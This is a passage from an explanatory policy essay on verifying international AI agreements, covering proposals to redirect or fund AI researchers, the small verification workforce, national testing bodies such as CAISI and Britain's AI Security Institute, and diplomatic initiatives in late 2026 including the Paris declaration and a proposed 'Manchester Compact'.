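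Paying AI researchers not to do dangerous work would also be expensive. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Replacing their salaries at $500,000 each would cost $2.5 billion a year, more than five times what the science centre in Ukraine spent on projects in three decades. Many of them are not senior and would earn less, but a few would earn much more. A government could instead pay only the few hundred people thought to matter most, but it would then face the problem American officials had in Russia of deciding who really had dangerous knowledge.

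Money may not be the best way to reach these people. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support international tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. Some of them might accept lower pay to work on verification, or report a secret project if the law protected them. Scher and colleagues propose asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and point out that a 1992 American law set aside up to 750 visas for scientists from the former Soviet Union.

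IFP's plan is a closer counterpart to redirection, because researchers would change what they work on but stay with their employers. If automated AI research crossed an agreed danger threshold, the government would encourage companies to shift staff and chips to safety research or to practical uses of existing models. Companies would keep paying the salaries and could make money from the new products. But the plan has the same weakness as the Moscow grants, which left scientists at institutes that could return to weapons work. An AI company could move its researchers back to their earlier work even more quickly.

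IFP would also pay more people to work on verification, a field that by some optimistic estimates employs barely 50 people worldwide. A consortium led by the government and AI companies would fund engineers, run prize competitions and lend out hardware. Equipment is a serious obstacle because one advanced server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a good test cluster might cost tens of millions. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund prototypes, as it did in the 1960s with Project Vela's technology for detecting nuclear tests.

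Such a programme could give AI companies a stake in making an agreement workable. It could also repeat a mistake made in projects for Russian scientists, which American laboratories chose, supervised and profited from. Companies that help design the checks may prefer ones that cost them little and reveal less than they should. Independent testers would need the power to reject designs the companies favour.

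Several proposals would bring rival countries' experts together. IFP wants Washington to use its existing AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures, and national AI institutes to develop the technology jointly. Daley's model is the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades testing methods later used in the nuclear test ban. He accepts that AI is changing too fast for that timetable and suggests short rounds of tests, perhaps beginning with parallel national exercises or unofficial ones. Because joint tests would not require either country to accept limits first, they would be easier both to start and to abandon.

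### The bodies that exist now

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, is the main US civilian body for testing advanced AI. It has also examined foreign systems, including DeepSeek's models in 2025. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces chip export controls, so it holds some of the information needed to track chips. US intelligence agencies follow AI development abroad.

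IFP has asked the White House to define who does what, which suggests that the current division of responsibilities is unclear. IFP would make CAISI the government's centre of expertise, with at least $84 million a year and staff posted inside AI companies. President Trump has so far relied heavily on the companies. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that in September 2026 he brought together executives who signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation.

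Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body with a technical staff, tests advanced models and advises ministers on the models' dangers. Because it is not an intelligence service, it can work openly with companies and foreign governments.

The Cyberspace Administration of China has overseen security assessments of public generative AI services since 2023. The rules largely cover the content the services may generate and how companies run them. In 2025, a group of Chinese research institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association to represent the country in work with foreign AI institutes. Neither body has a publicly known role in monitoring AI projects abroad. Chinese intelligence agencies presumably do that work, but they publish little about it.

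Three diplomatic initiatives in November 2026 would give the testing bodies more to do. On 9 November governments and companies signed a declaration in Paris. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the areas that need "tangible and immediate results". The Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists as signatories nine governments, including Britain, France and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The American and Chinese governments are not among them.

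The signatories promised to develop common methods for evaluating models and to publish results that are not sensitive. Governments would give whistleblowers confidential channels, and developers would support independent testing "where appropriate". The signatories also committed to sharing information about serious incidents and to early-warning systems, but left open whether this would need a new mechanism for cooperation. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the French safety group CeSIA said the declaration lacked teeth. That criticism seems fair, but common tests would still help a later inspectorate, because states that measure models differently will struggle to agree on whether one is dangerous.

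Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN secretary-general António Guterres asked countries to create a framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). He suggested starting with agreed safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that states needed common methods to "evaluate and verify risks" (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). The UN's existing scientific panel on AI gives all members the same evidence, but it is not an inspection body.

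Britain's offer is the most practical. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims: human control, openness about risks, independent checks on developers and beneficial use. The AI Security Institute will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The government has set aside another £500 million for testing advanced AI, cyber defence and protecting public services, but did not say how much the institute would get.

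All three initiatives are mainly about checking what companies do. None gives an intelligence service the task of checking another government, protects its satellites from interference or sets rules for sharing what it finds. The talks therefore offer something to testing institutes but very little to the agencies that would have to look for a rival state's secret project.
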